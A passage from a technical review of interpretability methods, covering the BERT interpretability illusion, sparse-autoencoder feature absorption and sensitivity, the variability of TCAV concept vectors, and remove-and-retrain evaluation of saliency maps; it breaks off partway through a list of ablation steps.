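The choice of passages misled researchers before they used sparse autoencoders on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of single neurons in BERT's last layer. They used 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For neuron 221, the Quora sentences with the highest activations were questions about what a song means. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear meaning for the neuron, but that meaning would have depended on the collection.

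To see how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences, each set drawn from one of four collections. Some sets held the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, some held the top ten for a random direction in the activation space, and some held ten random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top or random ones. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

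The random directions are a null model, and they did as well as the neurons. So a clear pattern among a direction's top ten sentences is poor evidence that the network uses that direction to represent anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the shape of BERT's activation space. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and within a region similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest out along any direction are therefore often similar to one another. The annotators contributed too, since some reported patterns far more readily than others. The most unusual 1 per cent of the Quora sentences also took 48 per cent of the top places, but the illusion persisted without them.

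Some directions did keep their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word becomes steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rises. This held for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs in any one dataset, and for 1.9 per cent in all four. Even that small share is far more than expected by chance, since only 1.7 per cent of pairs would pass by luck in a single dataset. The researchers advise testing every interpretation on several datasets.

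This test could be more revealing for dictionary features than for BERT neurons. A BERT neuron has some activation on every sentence, so it has ten top examples in any collection. But a dictionary feature is inactive on almost everything, so it should have hardly any examples in a collection that lacks its concept. If it has many and they share another theme, its name is wrong or too narrow.

### Looking below the maximum

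Even within a single dataset, top examples, like optimized images, reveal little about how a feature behaves below its maximum. Bricken and colleagues found that 98 per cent of the tokens that activate the Arabic-script feature above 5 are in Arabic script, compared with only 25 per cent of those that barely activate it. They thought their earlier work had relied too much on top examples, because many neurons with several meanings seem to have only one at the top of their range. In their study of dictionaries, they therefore divided each feature's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled passages from all of them.

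Auto-interpretability scores also test a description on new text, including text on which the feature is inactive. But a low score may come from either a muddled feature or a poor description of a good one. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) avoids this ambiguity with an intruder test, which needs no description. A language model sees five passages, four that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and must pick out the one that doesn't. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The intruder activates some other feature, and random words in it are highlighted so that it looks like the rest. The test also gives separate results for strong and weak activations.

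### Active on the wrong text, or inactive on the right text

A feature named "Golden Gate Bridge" may be active on passages that have nothing to do with the bridge, or inactive on passages about it. Precision is the share of the feature's active passages that fit the name, and recall is the share of fitting passages on which the feature is active. Papers on SAEs often call these specificity and sensitivity.

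Precision is the easier one to check. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. For each of four features, a stronger model rated how well the feature's description fit about 1,000 passages that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). The descriptions fit strongly activating passages very well and weakly activating ones less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on similar bridges and other monuments. A feature for transit infrastructure was weakly active on assembly instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts.

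Templeton and colleagues suggest that the strength of a feature may reflect how confident the network is or how central the example is, or that the dictionary may have separated the concepts imperfectly. They are not very worried, because strong activations affect the output most. In the one-layer network that Bricken and colleagues studied, this follows almost directly from the fact that a feature's effect on the output scores is roughly proportional to its activation. Bricken and colleagues accept that the argument is not conclusive for larger networks.

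Low recall is harder to notice. A list of top examples can't reveal it, because every passage on the list activates the feature. Inactive passages chosen at random rarely reveal it either. Suppose one passage in 1,000 mentions a concept and the feature misses half of these. About one passage in 2,000 is a miss, so a test with 50 random inactive passages has only about one chance in 40 of including any, and the feature could still get an excellent score.

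Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble measuring recall because it is hard to collect text about a concept without bias. In one basic check, they found that the bridge feature was more active on average than any other feature on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. They left further tests of recall to future work.

In a comment on the paper, a reader reported finding text closely related to dangerous AI even among the weakest activations of a feature for that concept, such as a line about machines programmed to destroy all technology but their own. An alarm based on this feature would have missed that line if it ignored weak activations.

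### How a word can lose its first letter

Some gaps in recall have a systematic cause. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied these gaps in *A is for Absorption*, using spelling because people agree on a word's first letter. They gave words to the language model Gemma-2-2B and, for each letter, trained a linear classifier on the model's activations. Each classifier amounts to a CAV for a concept such as "starts with S". They then looked for matching features in Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries from Google DeepMind.

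In one dictionary of about 16,000 features, feature 6510 seemed to stand for words that start with S. Its F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall, was 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell that word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

Chanin and colleagues checked which feature carried the information about the letter instead. The direction of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the classifier's direction for S, about a fifth of the figure for feature 6510. But feature 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 is on other words, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as feature 6510 does on those words. Ablating feature 1085 damaged the model's answer far more than ablating any other feature. When they removed the S component from its direction before ablating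 it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

The sparsity penalty makes absorption profitable. In a simplified case, let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Most S words then have the activation vector s, while "short" has s + t. Two dictionaries can rebuild both vectors perfectly:

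| Dictionary | Features active on other S words | Features active on "short" | Penalty for "short" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate features | s at strength 1 | s and t, each at strength 1 | 2λ |
| With absorption | s at strength 1 | (s + t)/√2 at strength √2 | 1.41λ |

The version with absorption costs less, and an ordinary encoder can compute it:

general feature: ReLU((s − t) · x)

specific feature: ReLU(√2 t · x)

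On other S words these give 1 and 0, and on "short" they give 0 and √2. The reduction depends on "short" always starting with S. If t sometimes occurred without s, the specific feature would add an S that wasn't there, making the reconstruction less accurate.

Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all of them. When one occurred only together with another, more general feature, the SAE learned a version of the general feature that did not fire when the specific one was present. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not get rid of it. Sparser dictionaries tended to have letter features with high precision and low recall, less sparse ones tended to have the opposite, and none matched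 the simple linear classifier.

Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those with a capital "L". Splitting need not mislead users, since they can easily recognize both features and combine them. With absorption, a user can't tell from the top examples of feature 6510 that it has an exception, or from those of feature 1085 that it has anything to do with spelling.

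First letters are an unusual kind of concept, so the result may not extend to others. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also applies the test to families of concepts. Its strictest measure counts a case only if all the main features for a concept are inactive and some other feature supplies at least 40 per cent of the concept's direction. Researchers have also designed dictionaries to reduce the problem. *HiPACE* (2026) reports that Matryoshka dictionaries performed best on SAEBench, a benchmark that includes a test for absorption, when a moderate number of features were active at a time.

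### How often do features miss similar text?

The absorption test only works for concepts that the experimenter has chosen in advance. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test that doesn't require a chosen concept or a description of the feature. They collect 15 short excerpts that activate a feature, ask a language model to write ten new texts like them, and define the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activate it. They leave out the description because including it in early trials made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently since many descriptions were too general.

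They first tested a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million features. Most of the features they measured were quite sensitive. But of 1,347 features with an excellent score (at least 0.9) on the usual measure, auto-interpretability, 82 (6 per cent) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (2 per cent) on no more than a fifth.

Some of the new texts may have failed to activate the feature because they were poor matches for the original excerpts, so human annotators compared the two without knowing which were which. They judged 79 per cent of the failed texts to be indistinguishable from the original excerpts, compared with 83 per cent for actual excerpts. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated.

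Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The decline appeared in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues compared, including Matryoshka. These averages may well be too high, because the test includes only features that are active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and remain active on shortened excerpts. This excluded 79 per cent of the features in the million-feature dictionaries, so rare features and those that depend on a long context are mostly missing from the results.

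Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, looked at rarer features separately. To measure sensitivity, they paraphrased texts and checked whether the features active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. In TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, an older language model, they increased both the number of features, from 3,072 to 12,288, and the number active at a time. The sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common features fell less, from 0.998 to 0.956. Their "rare" features are active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of inputs, which is frequent for a million-feature dictionary.

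They then varied dictionary size and the number of active features separately. Dictionary size had little effect. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, even though reconstruction improved. This happens because TopK keeps only a fixed number of features, and many rare ones rank just above the cutoff, where a small change in wording can cause another feature to replace them. Among the active features closest to the cutoff, 94 per cent dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6 per cent of those farthest from it. Adding a training term that keeps the original features ranked above those closest to replacing them raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.8 percentage points, with little effect on reconstruction.

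The two studies differ on the causes. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls with dictionary size and rises with the number of active features, while Huang and colleagues found that size has almost no effect and that more active features are harmful. Differences in design may explain part of this. Tian and colleagues averaged over all qualifying features and used much larger dictionaries, mainly with JumpReLU, in which features do not compete to be active. Paraphrasing is also a different test, because it can remove the very word that a feature detects, in which case the feature should be inactive. Both studies nevertheless found features with convincing examples that often miss similar text, and neither reconstruction error nor the auto-interpretability score is a good indicator of this problem.

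### Which features does the reader get to see?

Even if every feature came with a fair sample of passages, a paper could still present only its best features. Bricken and colleagues admit that they cherry-picked the features in their case studies, such as Arabic script and DNA, because these are easy to analyse. To assess the rest, they drew features and neurons at random and had someone rate them without knowing which were which. The 14-point scale covered how confident the rater was in an interpretation, how well the activations and the effects on the output fitted it, and how specific it was. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not come up with a hypothesis.

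The sample was fairly small, at 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons, and the only rater was one of the paper's authors. Blinding limits the bias but may not remove it, since someone who has spent months with dictionaries could probably often recognize a feature. Bricken and colleagues published every feature of 90 dictionaries online, with an option to view the main one's features in random order, so readers can look at features that nobody selected. The collections of attractive images in earlier vision work rarely allowed this.

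The 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet drew sharper criticism. On the day it appeared, Casper (2024) praised its experiments in *EIS XIII* but complained of "illustrative examples, streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept". A streetlight demo shows a method where good results are easy to get, for instance by steering with a feature that happens to work well instead of starting from a change that someone needs. Casper also objected that the paper did not cite the BERT illusion, though he thought its methods were prone to it, and that it made overly broad claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models".

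Templeton and colleagues say they chose their four introductory features for their straightforward interpretations, not as a representative sample. They also inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by eye and found that the neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts. They then had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predict their activations on new text. The features scored significantly higher on average, and also did better on the 0-to-3 scale for precision.

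Casper's charge is therefore too strong if it means that the paper contains only hand-picked evidence. But the random samples show only that an average feature is easier to describe than an average neuron, which is easy to achieve if most neurons are as hard to interpret as those in the 2023 study. They also don't measure recall. The paper's more striking results, such as features that work across languages and images or that change the model's behaviour in sensible ways, come mostly from selected features. Some people who replied to Casper defended the paper on other grounds. One argued that it was important to learn whether the method works on a large model at all, and that outside researchers could not have run that experiment.

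A random sample also depends on which features the researchers count. If they leave out inactive features, the rest can have a high average score even when most of the dictionary is unused. Bricken and colleagues left out 460 of their 4,096 features, or 11 per cent, because they were never or extremely rarely active. When Neel Nanda repeated the work on another small model, more than half of the features were extremely rarely active, and nearly all of these responded to the same direction. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65 per cent of the features were not active on any of 10 million tokens.

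A sample of features also can't include concepts that the dictionary missed. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* compared 22 safety-related features from the smallest Claude dictionary with the features in the largest one, and found related features in the largest for only 7.

More recent work sometimes samples features by how often they are active. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a network that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. The researchers drew 150 features in equal numbers from three frequency bands and applied the intruder test to the 141 that were suitable. Of these, 61 did better than chance at the 5 per cent level, when about seven would be expected to do so by luck. An earlier version of the study found no difference in interpretability between stable and unstable features. It had drawn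 both groups from the most frequently active features, almost none of which had a clear meaning.

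## When does a concept vector measure the concept it is named after?

To make a concept activation vector, the user names a concept and then looks for a direction that matches it. Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), uses these vectors to score how a concept affects a class. If the vector doesn't match its name, the score measures the effect of something other than the named concept.

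### From stripes to a score

To find out whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the user first trains the linear classifier on striped and random pictures, which gives a vector v, scaled to length 1. The user then computes the sensitivity to stripes of each zebra photograph, which is the dot product of v with the gradient of the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. A score near 1 means that a small move towards "striped" raises the zebra score for almost every photograph, and a score near 0 means that it lowers the zebra score for almost every one. Here is a case with a layer of two units and four photographs:

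| Zebra photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity, v = (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity, v = (0.28, 0.96) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.52 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | 1.64 |
| D | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | −0.82 |
| TCAV score | | 0.75 | 0.5 |

With the first vector, three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. Only the sign counts, so photograph B contributes as much as A, although its sensitivity is a tenth as large. The second vector is about 21 degrees from the first and could come from the same striped pictures and a different random set. With this vector, B's sensitivity becomes negative and the score falls to 0.5, which means no consistent effect.

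### The checks that came with the method

Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained each vector many times, typically 500, with a new random set each time, and used a t-test to compare the scores with 0.5. They halved the significance threshold to correct for multiple tests and reported only the concepts that passed. At one layer of GoogLeNet, a vector for "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" always ranked as the most important for zebras.

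Kim and colleagues also used activation maximization to visualize the vectors for "knitted", "corgi" and "Siberian husky". The resulting images resembled those concepts, but the experiments with optimized images showed that such pictures are limited evidence of how a direction responds to ordinary photographs. They also ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector. The top three were pinstripes, which they link to the suits and ties that CEOs wear. They count this as evidence that the vector reflects its concept, but it also means that the "CEO" vector can respond to pinstriped cloth.

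The strongest evidence in "Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" comes from an experiment with an approximately known answer. The paper added captions to photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions that differed in how often the caption was wrong. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To see which each network had learned to use, the paper tested it on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. All four networks classified cabs mainly from the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture was high in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture.

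Fifty people recruited online then answered the same question using saliency maps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They identified the more important of the two concepts 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The comparison favours TCAV somewhat, because nobody tested how well people interpret its scores. The concept pictures were also unusually clean. For the caption vectors, Kim and colleagues kept the caption and shuffled all the other pixels. A user who wants a vector for "female" or "CEO" cannot isolate the concept that way.

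Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tested TCAV's sensitivities on single images. They trained a network to recognize cancer in tissue images, with extra contrast in the cancerous ones, then changed the contrast of test images by 3 per cent and recorded how far each prediction moved. The sensitivities correctly identified which of two images was more affected by contrast 45 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. A modified method, which takes a step along the vector and measures the change in the class probability, was right 83 to 92 per cent of the time. The sensitivities, which are the slopes that TCAV counts, can therefore be poor guides to the effect of a real change in the image. This doesn't refute TCAV's scores, which were meant for whole classes.

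### A stable score from an arbitrary vector

Instability is a problem for TCAV. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a user may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove, under mild assumptions, that the variance of a concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They found the same in experiments on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text.

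In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score hardly fell. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to images like photograph B. If an image's sensitivity is almost zero, the slightest change in the vector can flip the sensitivity's sign, however large N is. But averaging the scores of s separate runs divides the variance by s, so a user with 2,000 random pictures would get a more stable score from 20 runs with 100 pictures each than from one run with all of them.

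More random pictures and more runs can therefore make the result stable, but the proof doesn't require the concept pictures to have anything in common. The vector for a fixed collection of unrelated photographs would also converge as N grows, and its score could be stable too.

Such a score could easily differ from 0.5. If the network is linear after the chosen layer, as it nearly is close to the output, the gradient is the same for every zebra photograph, so every sensitivity has the same sign. As Pfau and colleagues point out, any vector then gets the most extreme score possible, 0 or 1. A large number of runs also makes the t-test sensitive to small effects. If 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is 4.5 standard errors from 0.5.

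Pfau and colleagues looked for false positives by pairing concepts with classes that seemed unrelated: colours with "apron" and textures with "great white shark". The t-test found a significant effect for every pairing at every layer tested. The network might use colour to recognise aprons, so some of these effects may be real. But Pfau and colleagues also got only significant results when they repeated two of Kim and colleagues' experiments, so the test didn't help separate relevant concepts from irrelevant ones.

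Their alternative is a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept pictures, trains vectors on the shuffled labels, and counts how often such a vector scores at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. For the shark, this reduced the share of significant results from 100 to 60 per cent. Combined with the modified sensitivity, it reduced the share to 13 per cent, and to zero after a correction for multiple tests. A permutation test is a better null model because its vectors are made in the same way as the real one, except that their labels are arbitrary. But a significant result shows only that the real labels matter. If the striped pictures are also brighter than the rest, shuffling removes both differences, so the result may be due to either.

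### The pictures behind the name

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained vectors for the same 32 concepts on two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Both times they used the same network, which classifies scenes such as bedrooms and corn fields. The table shows five concepts they picked at random. AUC is the chance that a concept's vector ranks a picture with the concept above one without it.

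| Concept | Cosine similarity of the two vectors | AUC, Pascal | AUC, ADE20k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | −0.024 | 82.8% | 92.6% |
| Bag | 0.006 | 75.4% | 79.4% |
| Pole | 0.059 | 79.3% | 89.0% |
| Box | 0.086 | 80.1% | 83.0% |
| Ceiling | 0.267 | 93.0% | 96.6% |

The classifiers worked well on both collections, but the average similarity between two vectors with the same name was below 0.09. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections caused this. For example, dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal pictures and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k pictures. The researchers recommend using concept pictures that resemble the network's training data.

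Part of the disagreement may also arise because a classifier is trained to detect a concept, and the best direction for detecting it can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose stripes add 1 to the first unit of a layer, while brightness adds an equal amount to both units, and that amount varies from picture to picture. The best way to detect stripes is to subtract the second unit from the first, which cancels brightness, so the classifier's vector points along (1, −1). But adding stripes to a picture moves the activations along (1, 0). For a class with the gradient (0, −1), the sensitivity along the classifier's vector is positive, although stripes have no effect on that class. In another collection of pictures, the classifier might have to cancel something other than brightness, and its vector would then point in a different direction.

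Using the difference between the average activations of the two sets fixes this. The result is (1, 0), because brightness averages out. Wenkmann and Garreau also found that this estimator gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing. But it works only if the two sets are equally bright on average. If the striped pictures are brighter by an average of 0.5, the difference becomes (1.5, 0.5), and the vector for stripes partly represents brightness.

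The choice of pictures without the concept matters just as much. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained a network to recognize melanoma, a skin cancer, and fitted vectors for signs that doctors look for, such as regular or irregular blood vessels. When the pictures without the concept were random skin images, the classifiers used to fit the vectors were right only 50 to 65 per cent of the time. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the structure, accuracy rose to 60 to 75 per cent, but vectors with opposite meanings were often the most similar to each other. For example, the vector for regular vessels had positive similarity with only one other vector, the one for irregular vessels.

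Nicolson and colleagues think the shared negative set is the cause, and a little algebra supports them. Let p be the change in activations when any vessels are visible, and let regular vessels add r to it while irregular ones subtract r. Compared with images that have no visible vessels, the two vectors point along p + r and p − r. Their dot product is

(p + r) · (p − r) = ‖p‖² − ‖r‖²

which is positive whenever p is longer than r. Both vectors then mostly mean "vessels are visible". Training a classifier on regular against irregular vessels would leave only r. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative CAV, and used one for zebras, with other textures in place of the random pictures. What the vector measures is then a contrast, such as "striped rather than dotted", and its name ought to say so.

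Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could give meaningful scores, although the melanoma scores looked convincing. Many agreed across layers, and irregular structures had high scores for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect. The scores also looked similar for both negative sets, even though some of the classifiers trained with random images did no better than guessing.

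### One name at several layers

Each concept vector belongs to one layer, and vectors with the same name can get contradictory scores at different layers. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured, textured shapes whose classes follow known rules. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the classifiers at both layers were more than 93 per cent accurate. In a network trained on ImageNet, "striped" seemed to have a positive influence on both the tiger and leopard classes late in the network but no influence earlier.

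To measure how often this happens, they computed

consistency = |2(a − 0.5)|

where a is the share of layers at which the concept's score is above the average for random vectors. Consistency is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they are evenly split. It averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on ImageNet. Complete disagreement was rare, but 23 per cent of the results on Elements and 14 per cent on ImageNet were at 0.5 or below, so that at most three layers in four agreed.

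More pictures won't remove the disagreement. Nicolson and colleagues prove that two vectors in different layers can have exactly the same effect on every input only if the function between the layers is the sum of a linear part and a part that is periodic along the first vector. Functions between real layers are unlikely to have this form. The vectors may well represent different aspects of stripes, in which case neither score is wrong and the shared name is too coarse. Nicolson and colleagues advise fitting vectors at several layers so that users at least see the disagreement.

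### Concepts that occur together

A vector can also represent a second concept that tends to appear with the first, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They trained networks on different versions of Elements. In one version, shapes and colours were independent, and only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores for the class "striped triangles" at several layers. In another, triangles came in all colours, but only triangles were red. "Red" then had a high score too, although the class still depended only on stripes and shape.

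They consider this score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. That result makes it unlikely that the network needs red, but the network could still use red as extra evidence without making mistakes, because every red shape in this version of the data is a triangle. Testing the network on pictures of red striped squares, which were not in its training data, would show whether it uses red.

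In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) varied the correlation while keeping the network fixed. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images in which some melanomas carried the dark ring of a microscope lens, so that it learned to use the ring as a shortcut. They fitted vectors for a printed timestamp, which was absent from the training images, on test images in which the correlation between timestamps and rings ranged from 0.32 to 0.95. They expressed each concept's importance as a share of the total for 18 items, so an equal split would give each about 5.6 per cent. The timestamp's share varied between 0.5 and 11 per cent with the usual TCAV score, but stayed at about 9 per cent when they computed the vectors as the difference of averages.

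Rane and colleagues assume the correct answer is zero, but a network can react to something it has never seen. The swings are harder to dismiss, because the network and the timestamp stayed the same and only the set of test images changed.

Their own method, ICON, considers all the named concepts and the class label together. It finds combinations of concepts that vary with combinations of units, then divides the layer's variance among the concepts, strongest first. A weaker concept is assigned only the variance that the stronger ones leave unexplained. ICON assigned less than 1 per cent of the variance to the timestamp in every case. In simulations with 90 networks and known answers, its error at the second-to-last layer was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods.

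Giving the shared part to the strongest concept is a convention, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge, because the data can't determine which of two correlated concepts it belongs to. Another proposed remedy, forcing the vectors to be at right angles, also requires a choice about how to divide the shared part. A significance test doesn't address the problem. If every striped picture in a collection shows an animal, each of the 500 runs includes the animals, and the score is stable because the mistake is the same every time. More pictures help only if they show one concept without the other, such as pictures of striped shirts and of animals without stripes. For concepts that nearly always occur together, a user may have to make artificial ones.

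### Who chooses the list of concepts?

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thought of. ICON also measures the variance that no named concept explains, which gives some idea of how much a list of concepts leaves out. In the skin-cancer networks, nine artifacts and nine classes left about 80 per cent or more of the variance unexplained at every hidden layer. Some of this may be due to concepts missing from the list and some to concepts that the network represents non-linearly, and ICON can't separate the two.

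The concepts on the list may also be harder to learn from a network's activations than the class they are supposed to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how well linear classifiers could learn each concept from those activations. Adjusted for how common each item is, the median score was 7.6 per cent for a standard set of concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scene classes. Another method, which writes a prediction as a weighted sum of concepts, explained "bathroom" by toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom".

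If a network recognized bathrooms by first recognizing toilets, we would expect toilets to be easier to learn than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a network could classify reliably by combining many signs that are each unreliable alone.

Longer lists of concepts are harder for people to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in a photograph and to guess which of four classes the network had predicted. With 8 concepts to check, participants found 72 per cent of those present and took a median of 17 seconds per photograph. With 32 concepts, they found 57 per cent and took 46 seconds. Their answers led to the right class about 64 per cent of the time with either number of concepts, compared with 60 per cent for people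 who saw only example photographs for each class. Given a choice of explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82 per cent preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6 per cent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest a limit of 32. This limit applies to weighted lists of concepts shown to people with little technical background, and an engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

### From a direction to a name

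To build a CAV, a user chooses a concept, such as stripes, and then uses example pictures to find a direction for it. In a feature dictionary, the directions are learned first and named afterwards, so a user's choice of striped pictures can't distort them, although the choice of training data can. The mismatch between a dictionary direction and its name arises at the naming step.

Correlated concepts also cause trouble in feature dictionaries. Suppose red shapes and triangles only ever occur together. One feature for the pair has a lower sparsity penalty than two separate features, for the same reason that absorption lowers the penalty, so training would tend to merge them. Whoever names the feature sees only red triangles and may call it "red" or "triangle". Both names predict its activity perfectly on new examples from the same source, so both get the same auto-interpretability score. As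 with CAVs, more examples of the same kind don't help distinguish the two names, but a red square or a blue triangle would. This is why near misses are better evidence for a description than random inactive examples.

A wrong name is easier to correct for a dictionary feature than for a CAV. A language model described one feature in terms of jobs and responsibilities, although it was active on the single word "tasks". That feature needs only a new label, and its direction and activations stay the same. Correcting a CAV means collecting different pictures, which produces a new vector and a new score. In both cases, the right name doesn't establish whether the network relies on the direction. For dictionary features, finding that out takes an intervention.

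However, a dictionary may have no feature that matches the concept a user cares about. The feature for words that start with S was inactive on "short", and none of the dictionaries in that study matched a linear classifier trained on first letters. If someone can define a concept in advance and choose good examples of it, the older approach of fitting a direction to a named concept may capture it more completely.

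## Does the network use the features a dictionary finds?

Vision researchers tested saliency maps by removing the pixels the maps marked as important and checking how the output changed. Researchers now test feature dictionaries the same way, by removing features inside the network. In both cases, the output may change merely because the removal creates images or activations unlike those the network normally processes.

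### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the size of this problem for pixels. They replaced a random 90 per cent of each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information. The original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

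They used this to build a test of saliency methods called remove and retrain. For each method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance and replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour. They then trained five new networks on the altered images at each level. Better saliency maps should lead to lower accuracy in the new networks. As controls, they ranked pixels at random and with an edge filter.

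A small artificial dataset shows why retraining matters. Only 4 of its 16 inputs carried information, and Hooker and colleagues ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. As they removed inputs in that order, accuracy soon fell if they didn't retrain the model, which made the ranking look good. When they did retrain it, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

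The table shows accuracy on ImageNet after removing the top 90 per cent of pixels. The last column is for SmoothGrad-Squared, a variant of SmoothGrad that squares its 15 maps before averaging them.

| Ranking | Single map | SmoothGrad-Squared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random pixels | 63.5% | |
| Edge filter | 65.9% | |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 11.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 29.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 15.5% |

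All three basic methods did worse than random pixels. Results on bird and food photographs were similar, though guided backpropagation slightly beat random pixels when only 10 per cent were removed. SmoothGrad-Squared and the closely related VarGrad did far better than random on all three datasets.

The basic methods failed partly because of the signs of their attributions. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed value, so pixels with strong negative attributions ranked lowest. When they squared the single maps, which removes the signs, the basic methods did slightly better than random.

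The shape of the map matters too. When the missing pixels are scattered, a new network can work out much of what they showed from neighbouring pixels. It can't do this when a whole object is missing, and Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the same test on small photographs and found that smooth maps such as Grad-CAM's did best, and that smoothing another method's maps raised its performance to about the same level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

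Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new network may rely on pixels that the original one ignored. The test measures how much information about the class is lost when the pixels a map highlights are removed. If the same information is present in several places, accuracy may not fall until it has been removed from all of them, even if the original network used only one.

### Removing or adding a feature

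With dictionary features, researchers intervene inside the network and keep its weights as they are. Ablating a feature on a piece of text takes four steps:

1. Run the text through the network up to the dictionary's layer, and use the encoder to compute the feature's strength z on each token.
2. Subtract the feature's contribution from the activation vector. If d is the feature's direction, the new vector is x′ = x − zd.
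3. Run the remaining layers on the new vectors.
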